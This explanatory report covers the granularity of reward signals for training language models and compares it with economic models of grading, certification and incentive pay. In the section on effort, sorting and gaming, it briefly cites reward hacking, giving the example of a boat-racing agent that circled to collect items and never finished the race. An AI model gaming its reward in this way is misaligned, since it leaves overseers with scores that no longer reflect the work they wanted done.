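# How Coarse or Fine Reward Signals Should Be for Agents That Learn from Evaluators

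## Reward signals, and what makes them coarse or fine

A reward signal is a number, such as a school grade, that a learner receives for a piece of work and learns to increase. Developers of AI systems also use reward signals to train language models, which produce answers, receive a grade for each and shift towards the kinds of answer that earned higher grades. The evaluator is whatever assigns the grade, such as a teacher, a computer program or another model. The signal's granularity is the number of different grades the evaluator may give. A signal with few possible grades is coarse, and one with many is fine.

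For example, a learner might be asked how long it takes to fill an empty 240-litre tank when a tap adds 12 litres a minute and a leak drains 2 litres a minute. The correct answer is 24 minutes, but the learner finds the net flow of 10 litres a minute, then divides incorrectly and answers 22. A pass/fail evaluator would fail this answer. It might earn a C on a scale from A to F, a 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 0.62 as a decimal score.

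The fail lets the learner drop this answer and try something else, but a blank page would have earned the same mark. The C shows that the attempt was better than an F. If the previous attempt had earned 5 out of 10, the 6 shows progress that letter grades might miss, because both attempts could earn a C. The decimal score can show even smaller changes, such as from 0.61 to 0.62, if the evaluator can tell two such answers apart. None of the four grades shows that the mistake was in the division.

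### How a language model learns from rewards

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token and draws one according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many different outputs. In reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, the policy is the rule that picks the next action. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model as the policy and its tokens as the actions.

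Training runs in a loop. The policy receives a prompt and writes several outputs, and the evaluator gives each output a reward. The training algorithm then changes the policy's parameters a little, making the tokens in higher-reward outputs more probable and those in lower-reward outputs less probable. In the next round, the updated policy writes outputs for new prompts.

"Better" here needs a standard of comparison. This is the baseline, an estimate of the reward that the policy usually earns on that prompt, and an output's reward minus the baseline is its advantage. A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely; the larger the number, the harder the push. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, takes its baseline from a second model, typically about as large as the policy, which learns to predict rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization,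 or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second model. It samples a group of outputs to the same prompt (64 of them in the original training run) and uses their average reward as the baseline. It also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The original GRPO also limits the size of each step and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, but neither affects how it computes advantages from rewards.

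A group of four outputs to the tank problem, each scored out of 10, illustrates the calculation. The first gives 24 without units and scores 9. The second has the slip in the division and scores 6. The third ignores the leak, answers 20 and scores 3. The fourth is a bare guess of 100 and scores 0. The average is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 3.35, so the second output has an advantage of (6 − 4.5) / 3.35, or +0.45. The table repeats the calculation for letter grades, with A counting as 4 points and F as 0, and for a pass mark of 8.

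| Output | Mark out of 10 | Advantage | Letter | Advantage | Pass/fail | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24, units missing | 9 | +1.34 | A (4) | +1.51 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 22, slip in the division | 6 | +0.45 | C (2) | +0.30 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 20, leak ignored | 3 | −0.45 | F (0) | −0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 100, no working | 0 | −1.34 | F (0) | −0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |

Marks out of ten make the output with the slip more likely, while pass/fail grading makes it and the bare guess less likely by the same amount. It is not obvious which a developer should want, because basic GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage. A positive advantage strengthens the faulty division along with the correct set-up, and a negative one weakens both.

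The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as depending entirely on an output's value relative to its peers from the same prompt. Adding a point to all four marks, or multiplying them all by a hundred, would not change the advantages, and a group whose outputs all tie produces no update. An evaluator that only ever awards 0 or 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 1,000 therefore gives the learner the same signal as pass/fail marking.

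### Verifiers, judges, reward models and rubrics

A verifier is a program that checks an output against a known answer or a set of tests. In mathematics it is usually pass/fail. For example, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, use a verifier that gives 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a finer option for when the correct answer is a set of items, in which the verifier bases the reward on how much the output overlaps with that set. A reward above the minimum for a partly correct output is called partial credit.

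Many tasks have no answer key. For these, a developer can prompt a language model, called a judge, to grade the outputs. The prompt sets the grading scale. In one set-up from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a judge scored each output from 1 to 10, and the researchers then rescaled the score to run from 0 to 1. The rescaled reward still has only ten levels.

Developers train a reward model to give each output a numerical score, usually using pairs of outputs in which a person has marked one as better. Training pushes the preferred output's score above the other's. The score is a decimal number with no fixed levels. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward model therefore puts all the outputs to a prompt in a strict order, even when some are equally good.

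A rubric is a list of criteria that an evaluator uses to grade an output. The usual formula multiplies the score on each criterion by a weight and adds up the results. Shan and Shao (2026) give its general form in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. In one version of their method, a judge decides separately whether the output meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

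Coarse verdicts can add up to a fine total. Ten yes/no items of equal weight allow eleven different rewards, from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth, and unequal weights allow more. Gunjal and colleagues give an essential item a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and the avoidance of a pitfall 0.9. With these weights, a rubric of four essential items, three important, two optional and one pitfall can produce 60 different totals, even though each verdict is still yes or no. A pass/fail verifier is equivalent to a rubric with one item.

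A developer who uses a rubric chooses granularity twice, once for the verdict on each criterion and once for the total score. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) vary the verdicts. Their judge answers true or false for each criterion in one condition and gives a rating from 0 to 10 in the other. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which allows only ten levels however long the rubric is.

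### Density, noise and cut-offs

Density is how often rewards arrive during a task, and it is separate from how many levels each reward has. One pass/fail mark at the end of a long solution is coarse and sparse. A tick or a cross after every line is also coarse, but dense. A single score such as 0.62 at the end is fine-grained but sparse.

Singh and colleagues define a dense reward as one that can give different parts of an output different credit, instead of giving every token the same credit. On the tank problem, such a reward could credit the correct set-up and penalize only the division. In one version, they cut an output into six segments and have the model write several continuations from each cut. The share that reach the correct answer is an estimate of how promising the solution is at that point, and each segment's reward is the change in that share from its start to its end.

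Researchers use "density" and "granularity" inconsistently, which makes their results easy to misread. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) uses "dense" for a reward that gives partial credit for a partly correct ordering and "sparse" for one that requires an exact match. Both rewards grade only the finished ordering, so they differ in granularity. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) does the opposite, using "reward granularity" for the choice between grading a solution's steps and grading its outcome, which is mostly a matter of density. Shan and Shao use "granularity" for the size of what is evaluated, from a token to a whole response, and also for splitting a broad criterion into checklist items. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate the two choices in their experiment, but they call the change from a 0/1 reward to a continuous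 one "density" and the spread of credit over an agent's turns "geometry". *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) is close to this report in its usage, since greater density there means scoring the steps as well as the whole response.

A reward can be made finer without being made denser. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a paper on models that use tools, includes a test of this kind. The researchers replaced an exact-match check on the final answer with a graded measure of its overlap with the reference answer, and kept the rest of the training pipeline the same.

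Judge noise, meaning differences in scores that do not reflect differences in quality, can occur on a scale with any number of levels. Viswanathan and colleagues asked reward models to score answers to the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic won the men's singles that year and Robert Farah won the men's doubles, so either name is a full answer. One reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, and it gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year. These scores are very fine, but in this case they partly reflect something other than correctness.

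A cut-off is the score at which one grade changes into the next. Two signals can have the same number of levels but different cut-offs. In the table the pass mark was 8. Lowering it to 5 lets the output with the slip pass and raises its advantage from −0.58 to +1.00, while the signal remains pass/fail. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the cut-off in an image experiment. A model had to draw a box around an object, and the underlying score was the area its box shared with the correct box, divided by the area the two covered together. Some runs set the pass mark at 0.5 and others at 0.75. Performance fell on tests stricter than the cut-off used in training, because a barely acceptable box and a nearly perfect one earn the same reward once both pass.

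### Measuring finely and reporting coarsely

An evaluator may measure quality in more detail than it reports. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) discusses organizations that certify products, which often measure quality in detail but publish "Pass" rather than "73 out of 100". For the American Energy Star label, for example, a third party has to measure how much energy an appliance uses, but the label shows only that the figure is below a threshold. Turning a fine score into a few levels before anyone uses it is called discretization.

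Judges also lose information when they answer in words. Before a judge writes "yes" or "no", it has a probability for each, and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the written verdict as a one-bit degradation of that probability. The verdict is "yes" whether the probability of "yes" was 0.51 or 0.99. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) explains that numerical scores lose information in the same way. For example, a judge might put 55% of its probability on a score of 7 for each of two answers, and the remaining 45% on 8 for one answer and on 6 for the other. If it reports its most likely score, both answers get a 7, although their probability-weighted averages are 7.45 and 6.55.

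Adding levels to a scale does not necessarily recover the difference between two answers. When Wang and colleagues moved from 9 levels to 99 and still took the judge's most likely score, the share of answer pairs that tied fell from 35% to 24% with the small model Llama-3.1-8B as judge, but rose from 17% to 20% with GPT-4o. A scale can also be finer than the evaluator's judgment. A teacher who can reliably sort essays into only three piles may still give an essay 74%, and the decimal place in the Wimbledon scores separates answers of equal merit.

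### Effort, sorting and gaming

Economists who study grades ask how the choice of scale affects effort (how hard people work for the grade), sorting and gaming. *Grading exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2010) models students who care about their rank in class. In that model, grouping exact scores into letter grades changes the incentive to work. In AI training, the nearest counterpart to effort is how far the rewards move the policy, and towards which outputs.

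Sorting means using grades to tell better candidates from worse ones. It matters most to whoever reads the grade, such as an employer or a customer. Harbaugh and Rasmusen measure it by the average squared error in the reader's estimate of quality. In AI training, sorting is good when better outputs to a prompt get higher rewards than worse ones.

Gaming means raising the grade without raising the quality it is meant to measure, as when a student memorizes the answers to last year's exam. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Yang and colleagues give the classic example of an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a small area, repeatedly collecting the same items, and never finished the race.

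## Economic models: how coarse grades change effort

Whether exact scores or letter grades make students work harder depends on what the students want. Dubey and Geanakoplos assume that students want to outrank their classmates. In their model, each student chooses how hard to work, and harder work tends to raise the score, though luck also affects it. Students with the same letter grade tie in the ranking, so extra work improves a student's rank only if it earns a higher grade.

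The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from their paper. A strong student scores between 70 and 90 without work and between 80 and 100 with work. A weak student scores between 40 and 60 without work and between 50 and 70 with work. All scores within a range are equally likely. If the teacher publishes exact scores, the strong student comes first whether or not either of them works, so neither gains by working.

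Now suppose the teacher gives an A for scores of 85 or more, a B for scores from 50 up to 85, and a C for anything lower. Working raises the strong student's chance of an A from 25% to 75%. The weak student gets a C half the time without working, and never gets one after working. A B is worth having for the weak student because the strong student sometimes gets a B too, and then the two tie.

Dubey and Geanakoplos prove that when students differ greatly in ability, the best absolute grading scheme is always coarse. It also awards fewer A's than there are top-quality students. Moving the cut-off for an A in the illustration shows why. In the table, the strong student's gain is the rise in the chance of finishing ahead, and the weak student's gain is the rise in the chance of a tie. Both gains are in percentage points and assume the other student works.

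| Lowest score for an A | Strong student's chance of an A when working | Strong student's gain from work | Weak student's gain from work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 100% | 50 | 0 |
| 85 | 75% | 50 | 12.5 |
| 90 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 95 | 25% | 25 | 37.5 |

With a cut-off of 70, the strong student gets an A without trying. At 80, the strong student has to work for it, but the weak student can never match a strong student who does. Between 80 and 90, raising the cut-off makes A's scarcer, which increases the weak student's incentive to work without reducing the strong student's. Above 90, even hard work often fails to earn an A, and the strong student's incentive shrinks.

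Absolute grading uses fixed cut-offs. In an earlier version of the paper, Dubey and Geanakoplos contrast an A for any score from 90 to 100 with a curve that gives an A to the top 15%. They prove that the absolute scale is better if students' scores are independent of each other. In the two-student class, a curve with one A would always give it to the strong student, so the incentive would disappear again. Independence matters because a curve corrects for shared bad luck, such as an unexpectedly hard exam that lowers everyone's score.

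Students of equal ability can overtake one another, so exact scores motivate them. Coarse grades may still be better, depending on how working and idle students' scores compare within each part of the scale. Suppose two students each score 40–60 when idle and 50–70 when working. A score between 50 and 60 is then equally likely from a working or an idle student, so ranking students within that band rewards only luck. Three grades with cut-offs at 50 and 60 therefore give as much incentive as exact scores. If idle students tended to score higher than working ones within the band, giving the whole band one grade would increase the incentive.

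These effects arise because the students care about rank. If the strong student in the first example also cared about the score itself, exact scores would give that student a reason to work, because work adds ten points on average.

### Grades as prizes

In Goel's (2023) *Optimal grading contests*, students care about wages instead of rank. They differ in how hard they find effort, and each knows only how hard it is for them. The school ranks them by effort, with no luck involved. Employers see only the grades, and pay each student the wage they expect someone with that grade to deserve. Unlike Harbaugh and Rasmusen, who study how much people learn from seeing only the grades, Goel asks which grades produce the most effort.

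A grade that covers several ranks is worth the average of what those ranks would be worth separately. Suppose employers would pay 9, 6 and 3 to students they knew to be first, second and third. Under a full ranking, those are the three prizes. If the bottom two students get the same grade, the prizes become 9, 4.5 and 4.5. Coarser grades therefore make the prizes more equal.

A larger first prize makes everyone work harder, and a larger last prize makes everyone work less. A larger middle prize makes weak students work harder, because those who expected to come last now have something better within reach. It also makes strong students work less, because second place becomes a more comfortable alternative to competing for first. The net effect depends on how many students there are of each kind.

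Goel's formulas show how much this can matter. Let F(θ) be the share of students whose cost per unit of effort is at most θ, on a scale from 0 to 1. If F(θ) = θ², most students find effort hard, and adding one unit to the second prize in a class of three raises average effort by 0.27. If F(θ) = θ^0.6, many students find effort very easy, and the same change lowers average effort by 3. With the prizes above, merging the bottom two ranks lowers average effort from 4.0 to 2.4 in the first class and raises it from 18 to 20.25 in the second.

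In general, the effect of prizes on average effort depends on the function h(t) = t / F⁻¹(t), where F⁻¹(t) is the cost that a share t of students do not exceed. Middle prizes raise average effort if h is increasing and lower it if h is decreasing. If h is concave, moving value from a lower middle prize to a higher one also raises effort, which favours fine grades. If h is convex, the same move lowers effort, which favours coarse grades. Goel acknowledges having no simple interpretation of what makes h concave or convex, but gives families of distributions for each combination of increasing or decreasing and concave or convex h.

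| Students in the example | Grades that produce the most effort |
|---|---|
| Mostly weak, with few very strong students | A full ranking |
| Mostly weak, with a dense cluster at the very bottom | Three grades: the best student, the worst student and everyone else |
| Mostly strong, with few very weak students | A leaderboard that ranks the top students and gives everyone below a cut-off the same grade |
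| Mostly strong, with a dense cluster at the very top | At most three grades, with the best student alone in the top one |

The best student always gets a separate grade, because the first prize has the largest effect on effort. If a designer could divide a fixed prize budget freely, giving all of it to the winner would produce the most effort in this kind of contest. A school cannot do that, because a grade's value depends entirely on what employers infer from it.

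Earlier work reached similarly mixed results by assuming that people care directly about status. As Goel summarizes it, status in Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007) depends on how many others are in the categories above and below one's own, and the best scheme can be a full ranking or just two grades, depending on the distribution of ability. Goel's model gives different results, partly because it allows for students who find effort almost no burden. Even in contest theory, then, whether coarse grades increase effort depends on who is competing, which a school may not know when it chooses the scale.

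### Strict and lenient pass marks

A designer who uses only two grades still has to choose how hard it is to pass. *School-Based Statistical Discrimination* (Bizzotto and Vigier, 2023) studies this choice when employers know which school a student attended and whether the student passed. Each student turns out to be either productive, and worth a wage of 1, or unproductive, and worth 0. Ability and effort both raise the chance of being productive. Grades contain errors, so a strict school fails some productive students, and a lenient one passes some unproductive students.

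To illustrate their formulas, a strict school might fail every unproductive student and half the productive ones, while a lenient school might pass every productive student and half the unproductive ones. At either school, being productive raises the chance of passing by 50 percentage points, so the reward for effort depends on the gap between the wages of students who pass and students who fail.

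| Share of students whom employers expect to be productive | Strict: wage after a pass / a fail | Lenient: wage after a pass / a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.33 / 0.00 |
| 80% | 1.00 / 0.67 | 0.89 / 0.00 |

When employers expect little of workers, a pass under a strict rule is strong evidence of ability and raises the wage by 0.89, compared with 0.33 under a lenient rule. When employers expect a lot, they can easily excuse a fail under a strict rule as an error, but a fail under a lenient rule is strong evidence of low ability. Bizzotto and Vigier prove that effort is highest under the strictest available rule when average ability is below a certain level, and under the most lenient rule when it is above that level.

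In the model, merging two schools that use the same grading rule increases total effort, because employers can no longer rely on the school's name and have to give the grade more weight. The best system is therefore either one school for everyone or two schools, a strict one for weaker students and a lenient one for stronger students. These results depend on employers having to guess what each student is worth. If grades were perfect, each student would be paid exactly that amount, and the school's reputation would not matter.

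### Grades that encourage or discourage

In the models so far, students work for a future grade. Micha, Sekar and Shah (2024), in *What is Best for Students, Numerical Scores or Letter Grades?*, look at what a grade does to the student after it arrives. Their students do not choose how hard to work. Each has a level of ability, q, and scores around that level with some luck. A grade above q encourages the student and raises q for the next test, and a grade below q discourages the student and lowers it:

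change in q = α × (grade − q)

The coefficient α has one value for encouragement and another for discouragement. Students interpret a letter grade as the midpoint of its score range, so an A− covering scores from 80 to 90 counts as 85.

A letter grade can make a disappointing score more or less discouraging. If an A− counts as 85 points, a student with an ability of 85 who scores 81 would be discouraged by the number, but the A− matches what the student expected. A student with an ability of 91 who scores 89 is two points short on the numerical scale but six points short with the A−.

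Micha and colleagues prove that, if abilities and scores are symmetric around the middle of the scale, the average change in ability after one test is

½ × (encouragement coefficient − discouragement coefficient) × average distance between grade and ability

Letter grades usually measure a student's ability less accurately than exact scores do, so they magnify whichever effect is stronger. The researchers expect discouragement to be stronger, citing psychological evidence that bad events affect people more than good ones. This would favour exact scores when there are two tests, such as a midterm and a final exam.

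Micha and colleagues simulated 5,000 students whose scores varied around their ability with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With four tests, numbers did better than letters whichever effect was stronger. When discouragement was stronger, letters started to do better after about six tests.

In a rough calculation, letter grades lower average ability more than exact scores do at first, but less after many grades. The calculation assumes coefficients of 0.2 for encouragement and 0.5 for discouragement, four letters that each cover 25 points, and students spread evenly within each range. After one grade, average ability has fallen by about 0.9 points with letters and 0.2 with exact scores. After five, both losses are about 0.9. After ten, the loss is about 0.3 with letters and 1.8 with exact scores. Students above a letter's midpoint drift down to it quickly and those below it climb slowly,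 but once they reach it, the letter matches what they already believe. Exact scores keep fluctuating, and each fluctuation does slightly more harm than good.

This depends heavily on students interpreting a letter grade as the midpoint of its range on every test. A student who knows their score is near the top of the B range might not be discouraged by a B.

### The case for fine measures

Economists have studied a similar choice in how firms pay employees. A firm cannot see how hard an employee works, but it can measure performance, which depends on both effort and luck. It can base pay on the exact measurement or pay a bonus when the measurement is above a cut-off.

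The classic argument for using detailed performance measures is Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle (1979), which holds that pay should depend on any measure that adds information about effort to what the firm already uses. This is because employees dislike pay that varies with luck, and a firm has to compensate them for that risk. Better information lets the firm reward effort while exposing employees to less risk.

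Suppose performance scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, centred on 60 for a hard worker and on 50 for an idle one. A score of 65 is 2.7 times as likely to come from the hard worker as from the idle one, and a score of 75 is 7.4 times as likely. A bonus for everyone above 60 rewards both scores equally, even though 75 is stronger evidence of hard work. *Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) explains that, under Holmström's assumptions, two levels of pay are exactly optimal only if the evidence comes in just two strengths.

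Under this principle, measures should be informative, but they need not have many levels. If every score between 50 and 60 were equally strong evidence of effort, paying more for 59 than for 51 would only add risk. The argument assumes that employees dislike risk; otherwise, extra noise in their pay would cost the firm nothing.

Nor does it follow that pay should rise in a straight line. Gibbons, in *Incentives Between Firms and Within*, derives the best contract of the form pay = s + b × output:

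b = 1 / (1 + r × σ² × c″)

Here r is the employee's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance due to luck, and c″ measures how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. Pay should vary less with output when luck plays a larger role or the employee is more averse to risk. But James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that even the best straight-line contract does worse than some others, including one with a single step.

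### When a single step is enough

Mirrlees's step is a rare and severe punishment. On the bell curves above, a hard worker scores below 30 about 0.13% of the time and an idle one about 2.3% of the time, or 17 times as often. Below 20, the ratio is 43. A firm can set the cut-off so low that a hard worker almost never falls below it, and make the penalty large enough to deter idleness. This contract provides nearly full incentives with almost no risk for those who work. It requires unlimited penalties, and scores that are ever stronger evidence of idleness the lower they fall. Frick and colleagues set a minimum wage in their model to rule it out.

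Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) derives a one-step bonus from nearly opposite assumptions. In his model, the employee is indifferent to risk and no court will enforce the bonus. The firm pays only because it values the continuing relationship, which limits how large a bonus it can credibly promise. Given this limit and the employee's indifference to risk, the firm should pay the largest bonus it can credibly promise for every score that is good evidence of effort, and no bonus for other scores.

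Suppose the largest credible bonus is 10. With the same bell curves, if the full bonus is paid for any score of 55 or above, a hard worker can expect 3.8 more than an idle one. If the bonus instead rises steadily from 0 at a score of 30 to 10 at a score of 80, the difference is only about 2.0, because most of the increase rewards score differences that effort rarely produces. Frick and colleagues point out that results like this depend on the employee being exactly indifferent to risk.

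In their own model, the employee is risk-averse, as in Holmström's, and the firm has a large amount of data, such as repeated scans of one manufactured item for defects. The firm combines the data into a score and pays a high wage above a cut-off and a low wage below it. As the amount of data grows, the cost of this contract approaches the cost under perfect monitoring at the fastest possible rate, which is exponential. The cost approaches that level much more slowly when pay is linear in the score.

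Frick and colleagues set a lenient pass mark, as low as it can be without making idleness worthwhile. With plenty of data, an idle employee is easy to detect, and the main waste comes from failing someone who did the work. This does not contradict Holmström, because for any given amount of data the best contract may still vary finely with the score. They show that the finer contract's advantage becomes negligible when data are abundant. Even then, the firm measures performance in great detail, and only the pay is coarse.

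Evidence may also end up coarse when measurement is expensive. *Optimal Monitoring Design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2020) models a firm that buys independent signals about effort at a constant price. The cheapest plan is to keep buying until the accumulated evidence reaches an upper or a lower threshold. Because the firm can stop at only two points, it pays only two wages. This result depends on the firm choosing how much evidence to collect, since a firm that received a detailed score for free would have no reason to stop early.

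### When nobody can check the evaluator

All of these contracts assume that the firm reports performance honestly, or at least that the employee can tell if it does not. MacLeod (2003), in *Optimal contracting with subjective evaluation*, drops that assumption and finds that the best contract compresses pay relative to one based on performance that others can verify.

A firm can save money by lying about a worker's performance. If a good report costs it a bonus of 10 and a bad report costs nothing, it will always want to give a bad one. Paying 10 either way removes this incentive, but after a bad report the money has to go to someone other than the worker. Lang (2023) traces the need for such third-party payments back to work from the 1980s. *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (2022), which builds on MacLeod, therefore specifies two amounts for each pair of reports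 by firm and worker, one that the worker receives and one that the firm pays.

Money that goes to a third party is a loss to the firm and employee together. When an employee works hard but has bad luck, that loss pays for a punishment nobody deserved. It therefore makes sense to reserve the punishment for reports that are the strongest evidence of idleness, and to pay the same amount for many of the other reports. Pay is coarse here because the evaluator has an incentive to misreport, so the coarseness would be worthwhile even if the evaluator could judge performance very precisely.

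Teachers may also depart from the best grading policy because careful grading takes effort. *Degrading the Grade* (2026) models a department chair who wants the policy that is best for students and an instructor who has to do the grading. In the model, grading takes the most effort under the best policy, and the instructor does not choose that policy even when everyone knows what it is.

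## Economic models: how coarse grades affect sorting and gaming

Grouping scores into grades discards information. An employer who sees only a B cannot tell the best B student from the worst, and will sometimes hire the wrong one. But this loss shrinks quickly as the number of grades rises. If students' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the employer estimates each student's quality as the average for their grade, then with n grades of equal width the average squared error is 1/(12n²).

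| Number of grades | Average squared error | Reduction compared with no grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no grading) | 0.0833 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.0208 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 96% |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 99% |

McAfee's *Coarse Matching* gets the same 75% in a different problem. Two groups, such as electricity customers and places in the queue for scarce power, must be paired, and the value of a pair is the product of its members' qualities. If both qualities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average value is 1/4 with random pairing and 1/3 with perfect pairing. Splitting each group into a top and a bottom half, then pairing at random top with top and bottom with bottom, gives an average of 5/16, which is three quarters of the way from random to perfect.

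For other distributions, McAfee proves that two classes achieve at least half of the gain from perfect pairing if the cut-off is at the average of either group and both groups' distributions meet two conditions. If F(x) is the share of a group with quality below x and f(x) is the group's density at x, then F/f must rise with x and (1 − F)/f must fall. The bell curve meets both conditions, and with it two classes achieve 64% of the gain.

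The conditions don't hold for distributions with many extreme values. A single cut-off can separate the best from the middle or the middle from the worst, but not both, and McAfee gives a family of distributions in which the share that two classes secure falls towards zero. More classes reduce the loss. In *Generalized coarse matching*, Shao (2016) derives limits on the loss with n classes that shrink in proportion to 1/n² for a wide range of matching problems.

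The placement of the cut-offs also matters. Lyu, Suen and Zhang (2024) show in *Coarse Information Design* that grades should be narrower where candidates are common and where small differences in quality matter most to the decision. If the aim is to minimize squared error, each cut-off should be halfway between the average qualities of the two grades it separates. For example, when low quality is common (a density of 2 − 2q at quality q), the best single cut-off is 0.38, and the averages on either side are 0.18 and 0.59.

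### When candidates can refuse to be graded

Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that coarse grades can add information when candidates choose whether to be graded, whereas in the cases discussed so far they can only lose it. In their model, a seller knows the quality of a product and decides whether to apply for a certificate. Applying costs c, measured in the same units as quality, and the seller's reward is the quality that buyers then expect. The certifier measures quality perfectly and wants buyers to be as well informed as possible.

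Suppose again that quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only sellers above some quality x apply, and buyers assume that an uncertified product has a quality of x/2. The weakest applicant gains x/2 by applying, which covers the cost c only if x is at least 2c. Buyers know the exact quality of every product above 2c but cannot tell the rest apart, so the average squared error of their estimates across all products is (2/3)c³.

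With pass/fail grading and a cut-off of 0.5, buyers expect a quality of 0.75 from products that pass and 0.25 from those without a certificate. Passing is therefore worth 0.5 even to a seller who barely qualifies, so every product above the cut-off gets a certificate as long as its cost, c, is no more than 0.5. Within that range the error is always 1/48, which is lower than the error with exact scores once c exceeds about 0.31.

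"Honors" grading reduces the error further, to (1/6)c³, a quarter of the error with exact scores alone. The certifier publishes exact scores from 2c upwards and gives a plain pass to products between c and 2c. A pass raises buyers' estimate from c/2 to 3c/2, just enough to cover the cost of applying.

| Cost of applying | Error with exact scores | Error with pass/fail | Error with honors |
|---|---|---|---|
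| 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0.0208 | 0.0002 |
| 0.3 | 0.0180 | 0.0208 | 0.0045 |
| 0.4 | 0.0427 | 0.0208 | 0.0107 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |

Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that exact scores are never best in this model, whatever the distribution of quality. A certifier that uses exact scores can always add a narrow "pass" band around the point where sellers stop applying. The products in the band are nearly equal, so grouping them hides little, and the band attracts sellers who would not otherwise apply. The best scheme is either pass/fail or honors, unless one scheme has to serve sellers with different reputations. In that case several letter grades can be best, because a middling grade may be worth the cost only to a seller buyers expect little from.

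The model predicts that voluntary labels will be coarse and mandatory ones fine. Harbaugh and Rasmusen checked this with environmental labels from OECD countries. Of the 174 voluntary labels for which they found data, only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades. This fits the prediction, although the sample of mandatory labels is small and they may differ from voluntary ones in other ways.

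Harbaugh and Rasmusen cite evidence against the rival explanation that coarse labels are used because they are easier to read. The US Federal Trade Commission considered replacing the exact figures on its compulsory energy label with stars, but its tests found that consumers learned most from exact running costs. In this model, there is no case for coarse grades if candidates cannot refuse to be graded.

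### When a school wants to place its students

A certifier of this kind wants to inform the public, but a school may care more about getting its students good jobs. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2010), in *Information Disclosure and Unraveling in Matching Markets*, give an example in which student ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at half the schools and from 0 to 50 at the other half. Job quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and employers hire students in order of expected ability.

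If every school reports ability exactly, a student with an ability of 50 outranks three quarters of all students and gets a job of quality 75. Students at a stronger school get jobs with an average quality of 62.5. If one of these stronger schools stops disclosing grades, employers treat all its students as having an ability of 50, and they all get jobs of quality 75.

This works because job quality rises quickly with ability up to 50 and slowly after that. The school gains more by making a weak student look average than it loses by making a strong student look average. If job quality rose faster towards the top, the school would do best to reveal every student's exact ability.

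The supply of good jobs is fixed, so the stronger schools cannot all gain this much. In equilibrium, they blur their transcripts until no student appears to have an ability above 75. Their students' average job quality is then 66.7, while the average at weaker schools, which report everything, falls from 37.5 to 33.3. Ostrovsky and Schwarz calculate that, if a match is worth ability times job quality, the blurring eliminates about 14% of the gain from perfect sorting over random assignment.

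Inconsistent grading by different teachers blurs transcripts just as a scale with few levels does. The equilibrium transcripts in this example still vary continuously, so employers cannot infer from a detailed scale that a school is telling them all it knows.

### Where a cut-off puts the incentive to game

Candidates can also change the score itself. Suppose, for illustration, that students' honest scores range evenly from 0 to 100, that the top of the scale is worth 10 units of effort more to a student than the bottom, and that inflating a score by d points takes d²/10 units. With a pass mark of 60, a student on 55 can pass with 2.5 units of effort, which is less than passing is worth. A student on 45 would need 22.5 units, which is more than passing is worth, and a student on 65 already passes. Only students with honest scores from 50 up to 60 therefore game the test.

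With exact scores, each point is worth 0.1 to every student. A student benefits from adding points until the effort of adding more outweighs that reward, which happens after half a point. The table also shows a scale of five grades, with cut-offs at 20, 40, 60 and 80 and a reward of 2.5 for crossing each. The table does not account for the limit at 100.

| Scale | Students who game | Most that anyone adds | Average inflation | Average cost per student |
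|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 10% | 10 points | 0.5 points | 0.33 |
| Five grades | 20% | 5 points | 0.5 points | 0.17 |
| Exact scores | 100% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.025 |

Average inflation is the same on all three scales, but the damage to sorting differs. Exact scores all rise by half a point, so the students stay in the same order and an employer can subtract the half point. Under pass/fail, a fifth of the students who pass should have failed, and the employer cannot tell which ones.

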